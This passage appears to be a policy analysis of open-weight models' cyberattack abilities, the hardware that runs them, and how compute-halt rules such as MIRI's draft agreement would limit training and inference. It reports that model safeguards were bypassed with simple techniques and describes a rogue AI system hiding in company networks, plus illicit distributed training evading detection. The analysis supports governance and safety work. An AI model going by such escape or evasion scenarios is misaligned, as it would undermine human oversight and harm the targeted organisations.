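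GLM-5.3 came out a month later and was much better at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders, did so in 56. So by the end of August, people could download a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release in April.

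Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to present open weights as dangerous, but other tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

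GLM-5.3 was far weaker at attacks with many dependent steps. The security research firm Irregular gave it 13 such scenarios, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

The safeguards in open models offer little protection. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the government tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model to refuse less, and the developer can't monitor their use or ban them.

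These results can't be applied to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the leading models now beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at solving laboratory problems. Some open models have probably reached this level too, if they trail in these fields by the four to eight months that the report gives for general ability, but that is an assumption. One working copy would be enough to give such advice, but the person receiving it would still have to do the laboratory work.

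### One server, one desktop, one gaming card

K3 needs a server with eight B300s, but GLM-5.3 probably fits on a much older one. Sources disagree about GLM-5.3's size. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives 744 billion for GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both versions use the same base model. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 160 GB or 372 GB. Either would fit on a node with eight H100s, although quantization might reduce quality somewhat if Z.ai did not train the model to run at 4 bits.

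DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at about 375 GB, also fits on an H100 node. DeepSeek's claim that the model beats V4 Pro has some outside support in at least one narrow field. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli company A Security, which created new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training. V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive closed model.

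All the models worked inside A Security's system of four agents, which gave them a list of places to look. This probably helped weaker models, since a real attacker also has to decide where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that failed on Zero Energy, so beating it does not show that V4.1-Flash is at the frontier.

Attacking a whole network is a harder test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports results from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated attacks, compared with 81% for a restricted-access OpenAI model. In the harder attack, which went through one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

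A desktop with 128 GB of memory can hold about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with room left for caches. GLM-5.3 is too large for one desktop even at the lower estimate of its size, though two joined by a cable could hold 160 GB. V4.1-Flash would need at least three desktops.

A 32 GB gaming card can hold a model of up to around 50 billion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. As of late November 2026, its list of findings had no newer estimate for such cards. If the pattern still held, the best model for a gaming card in December 2026 would be about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both from the end of 2025.

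That would make it very useful for programming and many other kinds of work, but not for a long attack. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.5 got about as far through "The Last Ones" as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 of the 32 steps. A gaming-card model would probably do worse. V4 Pro has about 30 times as many parameters as fit on the card, yet it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time.

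### Why benchmarks may flatter small models

Most benchmarks consist of short tasks, while a serious attack or research project has many steps that depend on one another. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$\text{chance of success} = p^{\,n}$$

K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which implies a success rate per step of $p = 0.1^{1/32} \approx 93\%$. The best closed model in the comparison succeeded in seven of ten, which implies about 99%. At these rates, K3 would complete a five-step task 70% of the time and the closed model 95%. On a hundred-step task, K3 would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts, and the closed model about once in three.

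Real steps differ in difficulty, and agents can recover from some mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows how two models can perform similarly on a short test and very differently on a long one. AISI found a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks, as the formula would predict, but it tested only a few long attacks. It also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they were bad at long-term planning.

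A model can also score higher by recalling its training data. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested how well GLM-5.3 found flaws in open-source software, code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In another test, the model kept reproducing code from memory after the researchers told it not to. Such recall would help much less against a company's private software, which the model has never seen.

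A third reason is that developers of small models can focus training on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. A small model trained this way can become very good at programming puzzles but know less about everything else, which may matter in a long task that involves unfamiliar systems.

Small operators can make up for some of this weakness by trying more often. If each K3 agent had a one-in-ten chance of completing "The Last Ones", ten agents would have a 65% chance of at least one success. One B300 node could run all ten attempts, at 100 million tokens each, in about six hours for $200. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner and make the other nine harder. More attempts also don't help when the chance of success is close to zero, as it seems to have been for GPT-5.6 Sol on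 Zero Energy.

### Do smaller models make the frontier irrelevant?

If last year's frontier abilities reach cheaper hardware every year, it may not matter much whether scattered hardware can run the largest models. An operator could wait for a smaller model with the same abilities. If open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. If Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards still held, and applied to hacking, a single card would be able to run a model with that ability by September 2027.

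The evidence for this argument is strongest for short, well-defined tasks. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's exploit writing within five months, and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working exploit from public information about known flaws. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and about $20. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper, more efficient models.

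For longer tasks, the evidence still favors large or closed models:

| Task | A model that has done it | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | one node with 8 × H100 |
| Writing exploits for known browser flaws | GLM-5.3 | one node with 8 × H100 |
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | Kimi K3, in 1 of 10 attempts | one node with 8 × B300 |
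| Taking over a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra | unknown, and the weights are closed |

A criminal who needs an exploit for a known flaw would gain little from a trillion-parameter model, but an AI system that has to break into well-defended companies, earn money and stay hidden for months would probably gain a lot. Both might use the same rented servers, so limiting the size of the models that small operators can run would hinder the AI system much more than the criminal.

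The argument from smaller models also depends on developers continuing to train new ones. A halt that stopped all training would leave small operators with the models that were public when it began. They could still improve the software around a model, and AISI expects that better tools and larger budgets would raise the scores of the models it tested. But those improvements would probably not be enough to reach Astra's level on a hardened network, since GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same company only a few months earlier and never succeeded on one.

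A narrower halt that banned only large new pretraining runs would slow the supply of better models much less. Z.ai says that every improvement in GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the additional training that a developer gives a finished base model. Such a ban would therefore not have prevented GLM-5.3, which was the biggest recent advance in hacking ability among open models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American models is that Z.ai is very good at its work. If so, its engineers could probably build better models from existing base models too.

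Closing the leading models to customers might slow open developers more than a ban on pretraining would. Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at writing exploits than the leading models. If open developers depend on distilling closed models, they would have less to learn from once they lost access. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they depend on distillation.

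If only American companies paused, Chinese developers could use even a short delay like Amodei's to catch up. Six months would be long enough for them to close most of the current gap, if their progress did not depend on new American models.

The starting date of a halt also matters, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A halt on training and releases in early July 2026 would have left GLM-5.2 as the best open model for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to hold back its weights for two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai published them at the end of August. A halt starting two months later would therefore have left small operators with GLM-5.3, which is about twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits and runs on the same server.

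## How would the rules of a halt change what the remaining hardware can do?

People who have downloaded open weights will still have them during a halt, so governments can limit the use of those models mainly by controlling hardware. How much hardware stays outside their control depends on who takes part in the halt and which machines its rules cover.

### Voluntary, national and international halts

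The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a voluntary stop by the five best-resourced AI developers would leave more than half of them unaffected. If the five largest owners also switched off their own chips, 5.8 million would remain. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures would work even for monitoring chips, because some owners would refuse and the others wouldn't trust one another.

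A national order would bind every owner in the country above whatever size it sets. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an earlier American proposal, made under an executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The government proposed that owners report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, with links faster than 300 Gbit/s. A halt with the same threshold would cover xAI and perhaps CoreWeave, but hardly anyone else outside the five largest owners.

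Even a much stricter American order would not cover chips abroad. Official Chinese purchases and state-backed projects outside the United States account for roughly 2.4 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips or those owned by private companies in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

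An international agreement could leave far less hardware. If it covered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and governments found them all, only the smallest owners would be exempt. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips hold perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents in total. About half of that would be in clusters of 16 or fewer if the pattern among larger clusters held at smaller sizes, but both the total and the share are guesses.

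| Halt | H100-equivalents outside the rules | Kimi K3 agents, with the middle case's other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The five best-resourced developers stop | over 10 million | over 1.2 million |
| The five largest owners also stop | 5.8 million | 725,000 |
| The United States stops all its chips | roughly 2.4 million or more | 300,000 or more |
| International limit of 16 H100-equivalents, fully enforced | perhaps 50,000 | almost none, because the clusters are too small for K3 |

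### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an agreement of this kind. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. It would also ban further training of existing models if that training used more than $10^{23}$ operations.

To enforce these bans, each country would have 120 days to find its "covered chip clusters", register them and bring them into declared facilities. A cluster is covered if its chips total more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or someone has networked them to work together. Large data centers could stay where they are, under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a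 larger site and use them remotely.

These numbers were chosen with training in mind. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. A 25 Gbit/s link is slower than the ones developers use for training but faster than almost any home connection.

In April 2026, MIRI extended the agreement to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). This change was also about training, because a site with more memory can train a larger copy of a model, which makes it easier to spread a training run over many small sites.

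A registered cluster could still run models. The agreement lets owners keep offering existing services such as ChatGPT while inspectors check that they aren't training new models. Inspectors could require slow links between chips, which would allow inference but make training impractical. They would have chips switched off only if they couldn't verify how the owner used them.

Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warn that if someone trains a dangerous model before a halt begins, the halt would also need controls on inference. Those controls would be more intrusive and less reliable, because it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous.

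That assessment may already be out of date. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work on the company's next models. A halt that began now might therefore need the controls on inference that the draft leaves out.

### Which servers and models fall under the limits

The limits restrict training far more than inference. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to train DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they could run it as soon as they had loaded the weights. V4 Pro's 865 GB fits within the 1,280 GB limit, but K3's 1,560 GB does not.

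The table applies both limits to single servers with eight chips, using the manufacturers' specifications.

| Eight-chip server | H100-equivalents | Memory | Must register? | Holds V4 Pro? | Holds K3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.5 | 640 GB | no | no | no |
| H20 | 1.2 | 768 GB | no | no | no |
| H100 | 8 | 640 GB | no | no | no |
| H200 | 8 | 1,128 GB | no | yes | no |
| B200 | about 18 | 1,440 to 1,536 GB | yes, on both limits | yes | no |
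| B300 | about 18 | 2,304 GB | yes, on both limits | yes | yes |
| MI355X | about 20 | 2,304 GB | yes, on both limits | yes | yes |

Any server that can hold K3 on its own would have to register. Rahman expects the memory limit to affect mainly owners of 17 or more chips, but a single server of the newest generation exceeds it.

The memory limit helps control inference, although MIRI added it for another reason. Two H200 servers in one room can together hold K3. The original draft allowed them because they add up to exactly 16 H100-equivalents, but their 2,256 GB of memory now puts them over the limit. The change matters even more for the H20, which has low computing power but a large memory. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, reports that an H20 is 20% faster than an H100 at inference. Under the computing power limit alone, someone could own about 106 H20s without registering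 them, but the memory limit reduces that to 13.

Models smaller than V4 Pro are harder to cover. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash probably fit on one server with eight H100s, and GLM-5.3 is among the best open models at hacking. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit were also halved to 640 GB, the H200 server would have to register. The H100 server would still be exempt because it would be exactly at both limits.

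A memory limit would have to be below about 375 GB to cover machines that can run V4.1-Flash, and a limit that low would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. Rahman sees it as an advantage that the 1,280 GB limit exempts research workstations and typical cloud servers for inference. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent large training runs, but the same exemption covers the machines that a small operator would use to run a model.

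The rules about links also suit training better than running models. Machines in a training run have to exchange updates, but two servers that each hold a complete model need to exchange only text, which takes far less than 25 Gbit/s. If a thousand agents on separate servers divide a project, it is unclear whether their servers count as "networked to perform workloads together". A halt meant to limit the number of agents would need a clearer definition.

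The rules would also have to specify which kinds of memory count toward the limit. The current limit covers only accelerator memory, so K3 could still run slowly for one user in a server's ordinary RAM.

If half of the 50,000 exempt H100-equivalents are in complete eight-chip servers, there would be about 3,100 of these servers. At ten agents per server, running 80% of the time, they could run about 25,000 agents on the smaller models without breaking the registration rule. Ten is a guess, because good measurements of agents on these older servers are lacking. The total is higher than the 7,200 K3 agents in the middle case because each copy of a smaller model needs one server instead of four.

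### What governments could find

Exempt servers matter only if small operators keep to the limits. Others might not register larger clusters, and how much that matters depends on how well governments can find those clusters.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find because of their size and power use, and many are already public knowledge. Intelligence services can probably also find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect that finding sites below 100 could be quite difficult. They set the limit at 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce.

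The authors based these estimates on judgment and cite no trial in which investigators searched for clusters of known sizes. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website give the same estimates in nearly the same words, so they are not independent support.

To find smaller sites, governments would rely more on records and people than on satellites. They could check sellers' records, interview technicians who build data centers and require owners to report their chips. The agreement also protects whistleblowers and lets the coalition inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Finding the large sites could take days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters into supervised buildings would take longer because some of those buildings may not exist yet.

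Registration could also be staged, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents registering within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give governments that wanted to cheat more time to hide chips.

Someone could also build a new cluster from loose chips that never belonged to a registered one. Under the draft, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. According to the paper, there probably won't be many loose chips missing once governments have catalogued the clusters, and whistleblowers would help to find new clusters.

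This reply is fairly convincing for training, because a serious run on loose chips would need thousands of them and many people to buy, install and maintain them. But even a very small remainder can matter for inference. If governments accounted for 99.9% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 20,000 would have as much computing power as 2,500 H200 servers, each of which could run V4 Pro.

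### How the remaining capacity changes with time

A voluntary halt would not stop chip production. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and smaller companies could buy the chips that the largest ones no longer wanted. The remaining capacity might therefore grow every year.

MIRI's agreement would have the opposite effect. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered cluster, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could limit production to little more than what owners needed to replace aging chips. Owners of unregistered clusters would get few or no replacements. They would also have trouble finding spare parts, because the agreement bans unauthorized sales of components from broken chips.

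How fast the remaining hardware would wear out is uncertain. Rahman cites a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That is about one failure per chip every 50,000 hours of use, or 5.7 years. At that rate, an eight-chip server would have a failure about every nine months. If every failure permanently destroyed a chip, the stock of chips would halve about every four years.

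Owners can repair many failures, so the actual loss could be slower at first. But Meta's chips were fairly new, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often chips that are six or eight years old fail. Many cloud operators still offer the V100 from 2017, so some chips can stay in use for a long time. Epoch AI expects a chip to last three to six years, but that may be too short an estimate for a halt, when owners can't replace old chips with better ones.

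Better software, by contrast, would let the remaining hardware do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one after three years to provide the same protection. Consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. This is their main reason for wanting to ban research into better training methods.

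A ban would probably slow such research without ending it. After corresponding with the agreement's authors, Rahman assumes that training software would still become 50% more efficient each year. Combining this with Meta's failure rate gives

$$\text{effective capacity after } t \text{ years} = e^{-0.175t} \times s^{t}$$

where $s$ is the yearly improvement in software and the capacity at the start is 1.

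| Years | No improvement ($s = 1$) | Slower progress ($s = 1.5$) | Recent progress ($s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 101 |

Any efficiency improvement faster than about 19% a year would outweigh the loss of failing chips. But these rates describe how quickly training new models becomes more efficient. An operator who only runs models that were public before the halt gets no benefit from a better training method until someone uses it to train a new model.

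That operator could still benefit from faster inference software, which the research ban does not clearly cover. V4 Pro's output per chip rose fivefold in the two months after April 2026, although such gains are probably largest soon after a model's release. Scher and colleagues recognize that new ways of prompting could also make an old model much more capable, and they want the coalition to track such methods. An operator with a fixed model and a shrinking stock of chips might therefore get more work done for a few years, until the loss of chips outweighed these gains.

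### Could scattered hardware train better models?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model in several places. Large companies can link their data centers, or a community can pool machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen linked data centers. Sites that large could hardly escape a halt, so training over the internet is the greater concern.

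In the simplest method, every machine sends its updates to the others after each training step. Over a 60 Mbit/s link, training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI. Another method, DiLoCo, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result. Exchanging changes once every 500 steps reduces the traffic 500-fold, and the sites can reduce it further by rounding the changes or sending only the largest ones.

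Network delay matters much less for this kind of training than for running a model across a swarm, because the sites don't have to exchange data for each token. When Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, the sites worked independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

But the copies drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one data center to get the same result.

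Public projects are still small. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Rahman describes a larger run from 2026, Covenant-72B, which used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about a twentieth of V4 Pro's total but already half of the agreement's limit for new models.

Decentralized projects have grown in scale about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. Epoch AI considers much larger decentralized runs technically feasible but doubts that these projects can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade. A halt would stop the leading companies' growth, so decentralized projects growing at their past rate would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But that rate is unlikely to continue under an agreement like MIRI's, because these projects recruit participants openly and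 their larger runs would be illegal.

Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who ignores the agreement, and found that training across many small sites could exceed every training limit that governments have set or researchers have proposed. The results for the largest runs are very uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. The simulated runs use up to 250 times more copies and models 10 to 300 times larger. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough new training text and that all sites finish their work on time.

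In the simulation, the memory limit forces the developer to use about five times as many sites. Rahman estimates that this adds roughly 50% to the cost of a run of $10^{25}$ operations, while MIRI's earlier summary says it nearly doubles the cost. Either way, the limit makes illegal training more expensive without preventing it. MIRI relies more on the fact that a large training network needs a lot of money and many technicians, any of whom could report it.

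*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This seems too pessimistic about training, as long as large runs still need thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. The objection is stronger for controls on inference, because one exempt server can already run V4 Pro.
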